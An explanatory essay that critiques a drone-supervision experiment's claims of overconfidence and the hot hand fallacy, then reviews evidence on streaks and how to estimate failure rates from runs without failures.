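They could have asked students directly how many of 100 drones following their plan would survive all ten junctions. The right answer is about 36 for a plan of five rounds at every junction and about 20 for a plan of eight. A student who planned five rounds and answered 70 would have overestimated the drone's chances. One who answered 36 and kept to the plan would have had some other reason for it or given the loss the wrong weight.

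### Other reasons to keep flying

Someone who enjoys gambling might fly on even if their beliefs are accurate. Protte and colleagues tested for this with the choices between a safe sum and an even chance of €30. A person who cares only about average pay switches to the safe sum when it reaches €15, while one who dislikes risk switches at a lower sum. Of the 105 students, 69 were risk averse, 11 were risk neutral and 10 were risk seeking. The other 15 switched back and forth too often to classify.

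Two thirds of the students were risk averse, so a taste for risk can't be the main explanation. Risk-averse students should stop before the benchmark, yet in both groups they flew past it at roughly 40% of junctions. They may have been less risk averse with the drone, which was worth €3.33, than in the lottery, which involved much more money, because people tend to be less averse to risk when less is at stake. But smaller stakes would at most make them indifferent to risk, and they would have to enjoy risk to fly on from an image worth 70.

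The results for the other students add little because they compare only ten people, and Protte and colleagues seem to have printed them under the wrong headings. They reported that risk-seeking students flew past the benchmark at an average of 52.57% of junctions in the open loop and 17.5% in the closed loop. The open loop had only four risk-seeking students, and if each planned ten junctions, their shares could average 17.5% but not 52.57%. The statistical tests also fit the figures better if the headings are swapped.

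Risk aversion helps explain the short flights. Risk-averse students in the closed loop stopped short of the benchmark at 35% of junctions, significantly more often than the others. Protte and colleagues accepted that risk preferences seemed to account for the underconfidence they observed. If so, "underconfidence" is the wrong word, because a person can see the odds correctly and still prefer not to risk losing the drone.

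**Small stakes.** Flying one more round from an image worth 70 or more costs an average of between 3 and 9 Taler (roughly 3 to 8 cents), depending on the junction and the image. A student may not have noticed a loss that small, or may not have cared. Protte and colleagues cited research suggesting that real money doesn't reduce overconfidence, but that research doesn't show that a few cents are enough to make people calculate carefully.

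**Curiosity.** In the closed loop, students saw right after each click whether the picture had improved. Some may have been willing to pay a few cents to find out, or to try for a perfect image. Curiosity could plausibly explain long flights in the closed loop, though no one measured it. It is a weaker explanation for the open loop, where students saw nothing until the end, however many rounds they chose.

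Protte and colleagues suspected that students would focus on the 2% risk of a crash in a single round and overlook how the risk accumulates. The chance of a crash is 15% over eight rounds at one junction and about 80% over all 80 rounds. At the closed-loop students' average of 5.89 rounds per junction, a drone would fly about 59 rounds over the whole task, with a 70% chance of a crash.

This probably explains part of what happened in the open loop, where students planned the whole task at once. A student who thinks a drone will very likely survive 80 rounds has little reason not to choose eight at every junction. Such a student would be overestimating their chances in Moore and Healy's sense, but because of faulty arithmetic rather than an inflated view of their own ability. Showing them the total risk of their plan might be enough to correct the error.

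In the closed loop, neglecting the total isn't enough to explain flights past 70, because even the next round alone isn't worth its risk. The student must also misjudge that round, for example by treating the 2% as close to zero. Protte and colleagues mentioned that people sometimes round small probabilities down to zero to avoid thinking about them.

But people also overestimate some risks. Moore and Healy listed several studies in which people overestimated small ones, including those of getting cancer and of dying within a year. Their theory would allow the same student to make both errors, because someone unsure about probabilities will tend to guess too high when a risk is small and too low when it is large. Such a student might overestimate the danger of one round and underestimate the danger of 80. It is impossible to tell which error mattered more without asking the students.

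### A study that asked people what they believed

In the introduction to his 2025 dissertation, Protte called the drone paper's approach to overconfidence "more traditional and simplified". The paper treated any gap between the best strategy and the actual one as overestimation, mainly to make the idea easy to transfer to control engineering. The dissertation also includes a later experiment on overplacement, in which he recorded people's choices, beliefs and reasons.

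That experiment, which Protte (2025) reports in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, repeats a 2005 study by Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini, who had groups vote on how to award a bonus. It would go either to the half of the group with the best scores on a vocabulary test or to each person who rolled a 4, 5 or 6 on a die. People who expect to beat most of the others should vote for the test, so Hoelzl and Rustichini treated the vote as a measure of confidence. When the test was hard and the bonus was real money, only 39% voted for the test, which they interpreted as underconfidence.

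Protte suspected that the two options differed in more than the chance of winning. The test always produced the same number of winners, but with dice everyone might win, which a generous person might prefer. He therefore ran one version with independent chances and another in which a lottery picked exactly half the group. The participants were German speakers recruited online, and the test had 20 word analogies with 30 seconds for each.

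The change to the lottery made no clear difference. The test received 74% of the votes in one version and 72% in the other, so the original study's underconfidence had disappeared. Protte couldn't fully explain why. One possible reason is that his test was easier. His participants answered 12.8 of the 20 questions correctly on average, compared with about 7 in the original hard test and 16 in the easy one. Moore and Healy would expect more people to place themselves above others on an easier test. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Protte's participants rated the test as difficult.

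A majority voting for the test doesn't prove overconfidence either. Suppose everyone in the better half of a group can answer a sample question, as can half of the others. Three quarters of the group will get it right, and each of them then has a two-in-three chance of being in the better half. All of them can sensibly vote for the test, although a third will lose. Economists call this "apparent" overconfidence, because people with limited information can show it without making any error in reasoning.

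Protte's participants used sample questions in this way. Of those who got all three right, 83% voted for the test, compared with 10% of those who got none right. 68% of participants voted in line with how they later performed. Participants' predictions of their own scores are better evidence of a real error, since they expected 13.9 correct answers and got 12.8. More than half overestimated their score and a third underestimated it.

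The comparison between votes and beliefs is most relevant to the drone experiment. Of the 98 participants who didn't expect to beat the group average, 40 voted for the test. They had said in advance that they weren't confident, but an observer who saw only their votes would have thought they were. Participants' written reasons help explain this. About a third of all participants cited confidence or the lack of it. Among those who voted for the test, 26% thought it fair to reward merit and 17% wanted the result to depend on themselves and not on luck. Protte sorted these answers into categories himself, and the reasons can overlap, so the percentages are only a guide.

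In the drone experiment, too, people could make a choice that looks confident without holding the belief that would justify it. Fairness and merit have no obvious part in deciding whether to fly a drone for another round, but people may keep flying because they are curious or don't care about a few cents.

Paying people according to the beliefs they state can distort what they report. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief Elicitation When More than Money Matters*, studied a common method in which a person's stated chance of success helps to determine whether they are paid for their own performance or by a random draw. They found that people reported chances 18% higher than they really believed, because they preferred to bet on themselves. Motives other than money accounted for 68% of the overconfidence that the usual method would have found. This would be less of a problem with drones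 that crash at random, since students wouldn't see a bet on the drone as a bet on themselves unless they believed that their ability affected its survival.

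## The hot hand fallacy, and whether streaks kept the drones flying

Protte and colleagues had another explanation for long flights, which applied only to students who saw their results. A closed-loop student whose first three pictures all improve the image may expect the streak to continue and send the drone round again, although the next picture has the same 50% chance of success as any other. If streaks led students to keep flying, the feedback would have caused some of the crashes, and operators might do better with less of it.

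### Two opposite mistakes and a real effect

People who believe in the hot hand think that good outcomes tend to cluster. Miller and Sanjurjo (2014), in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, point out that this belief is a fallacy only where good outcomes arrive at a constant rate. The drone's pictures met this condition because the computer gave every picture after the first a 50% chance of success.

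The gambler's fallacy is the opposite mistake, as when a roulette player thinks black is due after five reds in a row. One account, which Miller and Sanjurjo summarise, is that people make both errors because they expect random sequences to alternate more than they do. If they know that the wheel is random, they think a run of reds makes black more likely. If they aren't sure what produces the results, as in sport, the run looks too long to be chance, so they assume that something is causing it and will keep doing so.

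People also seem to treat streaks from machines and streaks from performers differently. Studer, Limbrick-Oldfield and Clark (2014), in *'Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!'*, distinguish runs of outcomes from a device, such as a roulette wheel, from streaks in a person's own successes. Researchers have mostly found the gambler's fallacy after runs from a device and belief in the hot hand after personal streaks. The drone task has features of both, because a computer decided every result but the students could easily think of a better image as their own success.

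Protte and colleagues considered the hot hand fallacy more harmful than the gambler's fallacy, because a student who expects a run of successes to end will stop early and spare the drone. But the gambler's fallacy has this effect only after successes. A student with an image worth 70 whose last two pictures failed may think an improvement is due and keep flying. Either fallacy can lead to an overlong flight, so researchers can't tell them apart by counting long flights.

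A hot hand can be real. In *Post-error recklessness and the hot hand*, Williams, Heathcote and colleagues (2016) had 67 Australian undergraduates look at four half-full buckets of dots on a screen and pick the one that was slowly filling up. Waiting made the choice easier but left time for fewer attempts. Unpaid players hurried after a mistake and were then less likely to be right than after a success, so their successes clustered. Players who earned money for each correct answer reacted to mistakes more cautiously. The streaks arose because the players' own behaviour changed their chances, whereas nothing the drone students did could make the next picture more likely to succeed.

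### The basketball evidence and its correction

The hot hand gets its name from basketball. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky examined whether players who have just scored several times are more likely to score again, as nearly all players, coaches and fans believed. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, re-examined the study's central experiment. In that experiment, 26 players from the Cornell University teams each shot, usually 100 times, from a distance where they were expected to score about half the time. On average, they made 49% of shots that followed three or more hits in a row and 45% of those that followed three or more misses. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Gilovich and his colleagues concluded that the hot hand was a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion", and it became a standard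 example of human irrationality.

Miller and Sanjurjo found an error in the comparison and illustrated it with coin tosses. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin three times, writes down the result of every toss that immediately follows a head, and works out the share of heads on the list. On average, this share is 5/12, or about 42%, rather than the one half that most people expect.

| Three tosses | Tosses that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
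|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

All eight sequences are equally likely. Two of them have no toss to write down, and the shares in the other six add up to 2.5, so the average is 2.5/6, or 5/12. The coin is fair, and four of the eight tosses in the middle column are heads. The average is below one half because each sequence counts once, however many tosses it contributes. For example, HHH contributes two heads and HTT one tail, but both have the same weight.

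The same bias appears when researchers calculate a percentage for each player and then average across players. Miller and Sanjurjo calculated that a player who takes 100 shots, each with a 50% chance of scoring, should appear to do about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The Cornell players did 4 points better, so they were 12 points above what chance would produce. When the correction used each player's own scoring rate and number of shots, the average gap was 13 points. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the NBA in 2015–16 was 12 points more accurate than the median one. The correction also raised the number of players who did better after hits than after misses from 15 to 19, out of the 25 for whom the gap could be calculated. A separate test, which avoids the bias by comparing each player's record with random reshufflings of the same hits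 and misses, gave a consistent result.

Miller and Sanjurjo ran their own experiment with Spanish semi-professionals and found that the effect varied from player to player. One man took 300 shots in each of six sessions, some of them six months apart, and showed a hot hand in nearly all of them. Some shooters in these experiments did worse after a run of hits. Teammates who hadn't watched the experiment could rank one another fairly well by how much they improved during a streak, so the players' beliefs were partly accurate.

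This doesn't settle how large the effect is, or whether players judge it correctly. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019) is more cautious about what a few shooting experiments can establish. It points to a conservative reading of the correction, which casts doubt on the evidence that people misperceive randomness but doesn't prove that they were right. Miller and Sanjurjo also accept that players and coaches may sometimes see a hot hand where there is none, or overreact to a real one.

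The correction doesn't affect the drone experiment. Gilovich and his colleagues had to estimate from the shots whether success was more likely after success, and the bias distorted their estimate. Protte and colleagues didn't need to estimate the chance of success because they had set it at 50%. They told the students this, so anyone who trusted a streak of good pictures was wrong whether or not basketball players have hot hands. The researchers also counted what students chose to do after a streak, regardless of whether the next picture succeeded.

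Still, the basketball results help explain why people might bring a belief in the hot hand to a task where it is false, since the belief is partly true in many activities. Even a real drone could have streaks, because a clear sky on one pass usually means a clear sky on the next. And when nobody knows how reliable a machine is, a run of successes is evidence of its reliability.

### After three gains in a row

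Protte and colleagues counted a junction as a "hot hand" if the first three pictures all improved the image, which took it to 70 Taler as fast as possible. The first improvement was certain, so only the other two depended on luck. Those two should occur together at about one junction in four, and did at 84 of the 344 junctions in the closed loop.

| | Flew past 70 | Did not | Share that flew past |
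|---|---|---|---|
| Three gains in a row | 70 | 14 | 83% |
| All other junctions | 123 | 137 | 47% |

They compared the two rows with a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts in a table differ from those expected if rows and columns were unrelated. The result was 33.46, which chance would almost never produce in a table this size. They concluded that the data strongly supported their second hypothesis, that immediate runs of success lead drone pilots into the hot hand fallacy.

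The problem is that a student can fly past 70 only after reaching it. After three gains in a row, every student had reached 70 and still had five rounds left in the battery. At some of the other 260 junctions, the student never reached 70 because of bad luck, a decision to stop early or a crash, yet these junctions still count as cases in which the student resisted the temptation to fly past it.

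A student who flew six rounds at every junction without looking at the results would always go past 70 where the first three pictures all brought gains, because they would fly three more rounds. At the other junctions, they would go past 70 only if the image reached it by the fifth round, which takes at least two successes in rounds 2 to 5.

Those four rounds can turn out in 16 equally likely ways. Four of these begin with two successes and so count as a hot hand. Seven of the other 12 contain at least two successes, so the student flies past 70 at 58% of the junctions without a hot hand. In the table, someone who ignores all feedback would appear to fly on after every streak but much less often without one.

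Other fixed plans create the same illusion. The following table leaves out the small effect of crashes.

| Rounds flown at every junction | Flies past 70 after three gains | Flies past 70 at other junctions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 33% |
| 6 | 100% | 58% |
| 7 | 100% | 75% |
| 8 | 100% | 85% |

A mixture of such students can come very close to the published gap between 83% and 47% without any belief in streaks. If five students in six always flew six rounds and the rest always flew three, they would fly past 70 after 83% of streaks and at 49% of other junctions. With 344 junctions, the chi-squared value would be about 31. The real students surely didn't behave so mechanically, but the comparison can't distinguish them from people who did.

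The test also treats the 344 junctions as independent, although they came from only 56 students. Seven students flew past 70 at every junction they reached, so a few people's habits appear in the table many times. Even with a fair comparison, this would make the result look more certain than it is.

### A fairer comparison

A better test would compare junctions where students reached 70 quickly with those where they reached it slowly, leaving out junctions where they never reached it. Protte and colleagues didn't report the slow group separately, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Among the decisions that didn't go past 70, the average student matched the benchmark at 25% of junctions and stopped short of it at 31%. If the same proportions hold when every junction counts equally, students reached 70 slowly at about 177 junctions and flew on at 123 of them, or roughly 70%. The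 gap then shrinks from 36 percentage points to about 14.

Even the smaller gap might have nothing to do with streaks, because a student who reaches 70 late has less time to fly past it. The student who always flies six rounds sometimes reaches 70 only in the sixth and then stops, as planned. This student flies past 70 at 78% of the junctions where they reached it slowly, compared with 100% of those where they reached it after three gains in a row.

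To isolate the effect of a streak, researchers would have to compare students whose images have the same value after the same number of rounds, but whose gains and failures came in a different order. After four rounds, for example, an image can be worth 70 because the last three pictures were a gain, a failure and a gain, or a failure followed by two gains. The remaining battery and the risk are also the same in both cases, but a student who trusts streaks should fly on more often in the second. Each pattern should occur at about one junction in eight if students fly that far, so the existing data may contain around 40 examples of each. That is enough to detect a large effect, but probably not a small one.

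### Students who said they followed streaks

There is some direct evidence that streaks mattered to a few people. A handful of closed-loop students wrote in the questionnaire that their strategy was to keep flying as long as the image kept improving. These students were using the feedback, unlike the imaginary students with fixed plans.

But the students could have used this strategy without believing that success makes further success more likely, because "stop at the first failure" is an easy rule to follow. They didn't report how likely they thought the next picture was. A handful of answers also can't explain flights past 70 at 193 junctions.

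The rule would also have led students to stop too early more often than too late. If the drone doesn't crash first, a student who follows the rule stops at 25 or 50 at three junctions out of four, because the second or third picture fails, and flies past 70 only at the other one. Protte and colleagues would therefore probably have classed a student who consistently followed streaks as underconfident.

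The streak rule is a bad rule because each success leaves less for the next picture to add, while a failure leaves the possible gain unchanged. Good strategies therefore continue after a failure and stop after enough successes. For example, "stop at 50 everywhere" keeps the drone flying until the first success after the initial picture, while the streak rule keeps it flying until the first failure. Success and failure are equally likely, so on average the drone flies the same number of rounds under both rules, and the same number of drones are lost. But "stop at 50" earns 598 Taler, while the streak rule earns about 559, hardly more than the 555 from taking a single picture at every junction.

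Even at the last junction, flying on from 70 makes sense only if the student believes the chance of another success is above 80%. A modest belief in the hot hand could therefore change the decision only for a student who was already underestimating the risk of a crash or the loss it would cause.

### Streaks, confidence and bets in other experiments

Studer and colleagues measured how confident people feel after a streak, which the drone experiment did not. They ran three experiments at Cambridge with about 40 students in each. The students predicted red or black on a computerised roulette wheel 90 times, with the last ten results on display. In the first and third experiments, they rated their confidence in each prediction on a nine-point scale. In the second, they instead bet between 10 and 90 pence on each prediction.

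All three groups showed the gambler's fallacy in their choice of colour. Each repetition of a colour cut the odds that a student would choose it next by about a quarter. The odds that a student would give an above-average confidence rating were about a third higher after a win than after a loss, but a longer winning streak didn't reliably raise them further. Studer and colleagues thus failed to reproduce the result of an influential earlier experiment by Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer, in which confidence rose steadily along winning streaks.

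Streaks affected bets differently from confidence. Winning streaks had no reliable effect on bets, but each further loss in a row raised the odds of an above-average bet by about 32%. Studer and colleagues interpreted this as loss chasing, an attempt to win back lost money, and warned against using bets as a simple measure of confidence. They excluded 22% to 30% of participants in each experiment, mostly students who always chose the same colour or gave the same rating or bet, so the results describe only people whose choices varied.

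Sending a drone round again is more like placing a bet than giving a rating. If the roulette results carry over, long flights are poor evidence of confidence, and failures might prolong them as much as successes do. Loss chasing would probably be weaker with the drone, though, because students lost no money when a picture was useless. They lost money only if the drone crashed, and after that they had no more decisions to make.

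The largest test of how lucky results affect expectations is in Roberts, Hastie and Todorov (2025), *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*. The paper reports five experiments with more than 12,000 people, most of whom tried to predict a series of fair coin tosses. Chance alone determined how many of the first five tosses each person got right. The researchers later asked how many of 20 further tosses they expected to predict correctly. The right answer is 10, regardless of how they did on the first five.

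For each additional correct prediction, people expected to get between 0.67 and 1.20 more right out of 20, or about 3 to 6 percentage points. In three of the experiments, people could also choose how many of the next five tosses they had to predict correctly to win a prize, with a larger prize for a harder target. Those who had been luckier chose harder targets, but only by an average of 0.10 to 0.17 of a toss for each earlier success.

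Participants who answered all four questions about probability correctly still expected more successes after being lucky, although in two of the three experiments that tested this, the effect was weaker for people who knew more. The drone students had also shown that they knew the crash risk, and these findings suggest that past outcomes can influence people's expectations even when they know the odds.

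However, the effect came from the number of successes, and streaks themselves seemed to add nothing. For the measures taken right after five tosses, Roberts and colleagues checked whether the length of a person's final winning streak mattered after accounting for their total wins. It generally didn't, and in the one exception a longer streak lowered expectations. The drone test can't separate the effect of a streak from that of the number of successes, because a student whose first three pictures all brought gains had both a streak and a perfect record.

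The changes in belief were also small compared with what a long flight would require. If each of the two lucky pictures in a drone streak raised a student's estimate by 6 points, the estimate would go from 50% to 62%, well short of 80%. The coin results can't be applied this exactly to drone flights, but they make it unlikely that optimism about the next picture explains most flights past 70.

Unlucky predictions made people more pessimistic than lucky ones made them optimistic, particularly with virtual coins, which some of the unlucky people suspected weren't random. In the drone task, feedback could therefore shorten flights as well as lengthen them. A student with this tendency might give up after two useless pictures, even though the image is still worth 25 and another round is a good bet at every junction.

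Roberts and colleagues also found that people didn't need to feel skilful to expect more success after a success. In the fifth experiment, some participants made no predictions and just tossed a virtual coin, earning money for heads. Each head they saw raised the number of heads they expected in the next 20 tosses by 0.87. Letting people choose between two coins made no difference. Klusowski and colleagues likewise found no evidence that having a choice makes people overconfident.

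Early success may also make people slower to react when things go wrong. In *Confidence Freeze* (2026), participants changed their strategy on 32% of trials when they hadn't just lost, 35% after one loss and 51% after two. The increase was smaller in a group that had had unusual success. A slower reaction would do no harm in the drone task, where a failed picture is no evidence about the next one, but an operator whose machine had actually begun to deteriorate would react too late.

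Choi and Son (2023), in *Metacognitive Awareness and the Hot Hand*, came closer to the drone decision by showing students streaks from a risky option that loses money on average. The students chose repeatedly between two cards, each with an even chance of winning. One card won or lost $40. The other won $80 or lost $200, for an average loss of $60 per choice. Before choosing, the students saw six earlier results of the worse card. They picked that card 51% of the time after a winning streak and 37% of the time after a losing one.

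An earlier task had measured how strongly each student expected streaks to continue. The half with the stronger belief chose the bad card 59% of the time after winning streaks and 35% after losing streaks. For the other half, the figures were 42% and 38%. This is fairly direct evidence that a streak can make people who believe in the hot hand more likely to take a bad risk. Unlike the drone test, this one compares the same choice after different histories.

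But the average effect is probably too large. Choi and Son tested 54 students and dropped the 13 who leaned towards the gambler's fallacy, which left only those who tended to expect streaks to continue. The students they dropped, nearly a quarter of the group, would probably have reacted less to winning streaks, or in the opposite direction. The remaining 41 were almost all women at one American college, and they received course credit, so the dollars were imaginary.

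The two researchers also tested whether people who are more aware of their own thinking can resist the fallacy. They measured this awareness in a separate card game by whether students felt more confident when choosing a good deck than a bad one. Greater awareness went with choosing the bad card less often after winning streaks, but only among students with a weaker belief in the hot hand. With about 20 people in each group, this result is at most suggestive, but it gives little reason to expect that asking operators to reflect on their judgement would be enough to counter the fallacy.

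The stakes in all these experiments were small or imaginary, but they are larger on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. When contestants land on a hidden square called a Daily Double, they decide how much of their winnings to bet on the next question before they see it. Tony Kukavica and Sridhar Narayanan of Stanford used an archive of 230,000 questions from 3,900 episodes to compare these bets with how well contestants then did. Levitt (2025) reports in *Does the Hot Hand Really Exist?* that contestants bet $100 to $500 more when they had been answering well. They were 1% to 8% more likely to get the next answer right, which could justify only 9% to 18% of the increase in their bets.

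The contestants had noticed a real effect but greatly overreacted to it. People in jobs that demand more quantitative or analytical skill overreacted less, but even economists and software engineers still overreacted. The improvement in performance faded after commercial breaks, so the researchers suspected that it came from concentration rather than confidence, which a short rest should not affect. A drone's chances don't depend on concentration, so an operator who reacted to streaks as these contestants did would be reacting to an effect that doesn't exist.

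Overreacting to a streak doesn't always make a decision worse. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014), a study of the IBM computer, found that human contestants usually bet too little on Daily Doubles. In one example, a contestant with a 70% chance of answering correctly should have bet their entire $10,400. A contestant who bets a few hundred dollars more because of a streak may therefore be doing the right thing for a bad reason. Similarly, a drone student with an image worth 50 at one of the last four junctions is right to fly another round, even if they do it only because the last picture was a success. Once the image is worth 70, the same optimism costs money at every junction.

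## What a run without failures says about a system

Unlike the drone students, supervisors of real machines seldom know the odds of failure. The operator of a new drone may not know whether it crashes once in ten flights or once in ten thousand, and has to judge how much evidence a run of safe flights provides about the crash rate.

### Fifty runs without a failure

Suppose a machine has completed 50 runs without failing, and its supervisor assumes that the runs are independent and that the failure rate is constant. A machine that fails on 1% of runs has a 61% chance of producing this record (0.99 to the 50th power). At a failure rate of 2% the chance is 36%, at 5% it is 8%, and at 10% it is only 0.5%. The record is strong evidence against a rate of 10%, but it barely helps the supervisor tell 1% from 2%.

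To estimate the failure rate from the record, the supervisor needs a starting belief about that rate, called a prior. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior weight of each possible rate by the chance that a machine with that rate would produce the record. The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n runs without failure, the weight of a rate p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average rate under these weights is 1/(n + 2). After 50 such runs, the supervisor should expect the next one to fail with probability 1/52, or about 1.9%.

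A machine with a failure rate of 5.8% would still complete 50 runs without a failure one time in 20, so a clean record of that length doesn't exclude this rate at the usual 95% level. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a shortcut to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. After more than 30 cases, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases, which gives 6% for 50 runs. By this rule, a supervisor needs about 300 clean runs to exclude a failure rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to exclude one above 0.1%.

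The best estimate and the upper limit can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a drone student at the last junction didn't know the crash rate, had flown 50 safe rounds and had an image worth 25 Taler. Another round would gain 12.5 Taler on average. At the best estimate of the crash risk, 1/52, the expected loss is 7.7 Taler, so the student should fly. At the upper limit of 6%, the expected loss is 24 Taler, so the student should stop. A student who wants the highest average pay should use 1/52, because that is the probability of a crash in the next round. The upper limit is more useful to someone who has to promise that the machine is safe.

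Using the upper limit out of caution can even make a danger look smaller. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows this with a medical case. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave false alarms. With the upper limit of 3/13,000 for false alarms, the chance was 1.8%. With the paper's best estimate of 1/14,000, it was 5.3%, about three times as high.

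Under the uniform prior, the chance that the machine also gets through its next 50 runs is 51/101, or about one half. Raising the single-run estimate of 51/52 to the 50th power gives only 38%, which is too low because it ignores that each further safe run would make a low failure rate more likely.

### How much the starting belief matters

A uniform prior implies that the first run has a one-half probability of failing, a risk nobody would accept when launching a drone. Winkler and colleagues objected to such priors for this reason, and also because priors that statisticians regard as equally neutral give different answers when there are no failures. After 50 runs without a failure, another common prior gives a failure risk of 1/102 on the 51st run instead of 1/52.

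Winkler and colleagues preferred a prior based on existing knowledge. In their example, an established contrast agent for X-rays causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The shortcut gives an upper limit of 1.8%. They used a prior centred on the old agent's risk of 0.15% and got an upper limit of 0.11% and a best estimate of 0.022%.

This example also shows why informed priors call for caution. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction, so the clean record was unsurprising. Yet it cut the estimated risk to a seventh, because the prior gave high probability to risks very close to zero. Similarly, a supervisor who already suspects that a machine is almost perfect will need few runs without failures to become convinced.

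Engineers who assess safety-critical software can limit this influence with conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend and then calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes the method. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a machine fails on at most 1% of runs, has no further opinion, and needs the rate to be no higher than 2%. In the worst case, there is an 80% chance that the failure rate is exactly 1% and a 20% chance that it is just above 2%. After 50 clean runs, confidence that the machine meets the requirement rises from 80% to only 87%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) applies the same idea to the chance that software will run without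 failure in future.

### When the runs are not independent or not alike

All these calculations treat 50 runs as 50 separate pieces of evidence, but failures can cluster. Salako and Zhao give the example of a self-driving car that meets a sudden change in driving conditions and makes several mistakes in a row. Software can also corrupt its internal state when it fails, which makes another failure more likely.

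When failures cluster, a clean record can be much weaker evidence of reliability, and Salako and Zhao found that a longer one can even lower an assessor's confidence. Suppose a supervisor thinks a machine is equally likely to be one of two types. The steady type fails on 1% of runs, independently. The erratic type works all day on nine days out of ten and fails all day on the tenth, so it fails ten times as often in the long run. The steady type has a 61% chance of completing 50 runs in one day without a failure, and the erratic type has a 90% chance. For 500 runs in a day, the chances are 0.7% and 90%. The supervisor's confidence that the machine is the steady type should therefore fall from 50% to 40% after 50 clean runs in a day, and to less than 1% after 500.

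In this example, a failure followed by a success on the same day would justify more confidence in the system, because it would rule out the moody type. This fits another of Salako and Zhao's results, that a perfect record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. But they also found that building confidence usually takes much more testing after each failure.

Conditions on the next run may also differ from those on earlier runs. If 40 of the 50 safe flights took place by day and 10 at night, and flying at night is a different task for the drone, then only the 10 night flights are evidence about the next night flight. With a uniform prior, the risk of failure on that flight is 1/12, or 8%. Supervisors often start a machine on easy jobs and move it to harder ones as it succeeds, so the record is least informative about the job they are about to assign. Machines that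 learn pose a further problem, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) raises for self-driving cars. When the learned part of the system changes, the failures that the car's safety equipment has to catch also change.

If an assessor can't tell from the record which kind of failure occurred, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence for every possibility and using the lowest.

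### Why rare disasters stay out of sight

A crash risk of 2% per round is high for an aircraft, but half of operators would fly 34 rounds without seeing a crash. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per flight, nine in ten would see no crash in 1,000 flights.

The problem is worse where a crash ends the sequence. If 1,000 operators start with identical drones that each have a 2% risk of crashing per round, about 503 are still flying after 34 rounds, all with perfect records. If a newcomer asked them how often drones crash, they would say "never", but they were just lucky. The newcomer would hear the same answer at any crash rate, and so would learn nothing about the rate without also counting the operators whose drones had crashed. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) similarly argues that where a robot's failure would be catastrophic, engineers effectively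 collect only data without catastrophes, so they should draw conclusions from it conservatively.

Even people who can survive a failure and keep count will often see too few. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, imagined 1,000 people who each observe 20 trials of an event with a probability of 10%. About 285 of them see it twice, which is the expected number, 323 see it more often and 392 see it once or not at all. The average across all 1,000 is correct, but more people underestimate the risk than overestimate it.

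### Choices learned from experience

People who read about a small risk often choose as if it were larger than it is. Hertwig and colleagues tested whether people who learn about a risk from experience do the opposite. They asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of options. Half read the payoffs and probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to sample its results before making one choice for real money.

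The choice most like a supervisor's was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from sampling. The two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points across all six problems, and each difference was in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare outcomes too little weight.

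Barron and Erev had found the same pattern in 2003 with people who chose repeatedly and saw each result, a setup closer to the closed loop. In one problem, 63% preferred an 80% chance of $4 to a certain $3, compared with 20% in an older study where people read the odds.

Much of the effect came from which outcomes the students happened to see in their samples. They sampled a median of 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. All 12 students who saw the loss of 32 less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent results also influenced choices more than earlier ones did, and a rare event is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes a person has seen. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of the final choices, and the first half predicted only 59%.

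Critics argued that luck in sampling might fully explain why people underweight rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, attribute this view to Fox and Hadar, and reply that underweighting goes beyond sampling error. *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* adds that the two groups differed in what they knew as well as in how they learned it. A student who had read the odds knew every possible outcome, while one who had never seen the loss of 32 didn't know that it existed. The dispute affects the remedy, because telling people the failure rate should fix the problem if they just haven't seen the rare event, but not if they also discount risks they know about.

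*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) suggests that telling people the odds isn't always enough. It pooled seven studies in which 841 students chose a house in one of three simulated villages on each of 400 rounds. One village was safe. In the other two, each house had a 0.9% chance of disaster per round, and these odds stayed on the screen throughout. For half the rounds, the risky villages earned students 25% less on average than the safe one, but students still chose them 48% of the time. Only about a quarter of students moved to the safe village straight after their first disaster, and 261 students had at least three disasters. The bonus was only about $2.50, so some may have preferred an eventful game.

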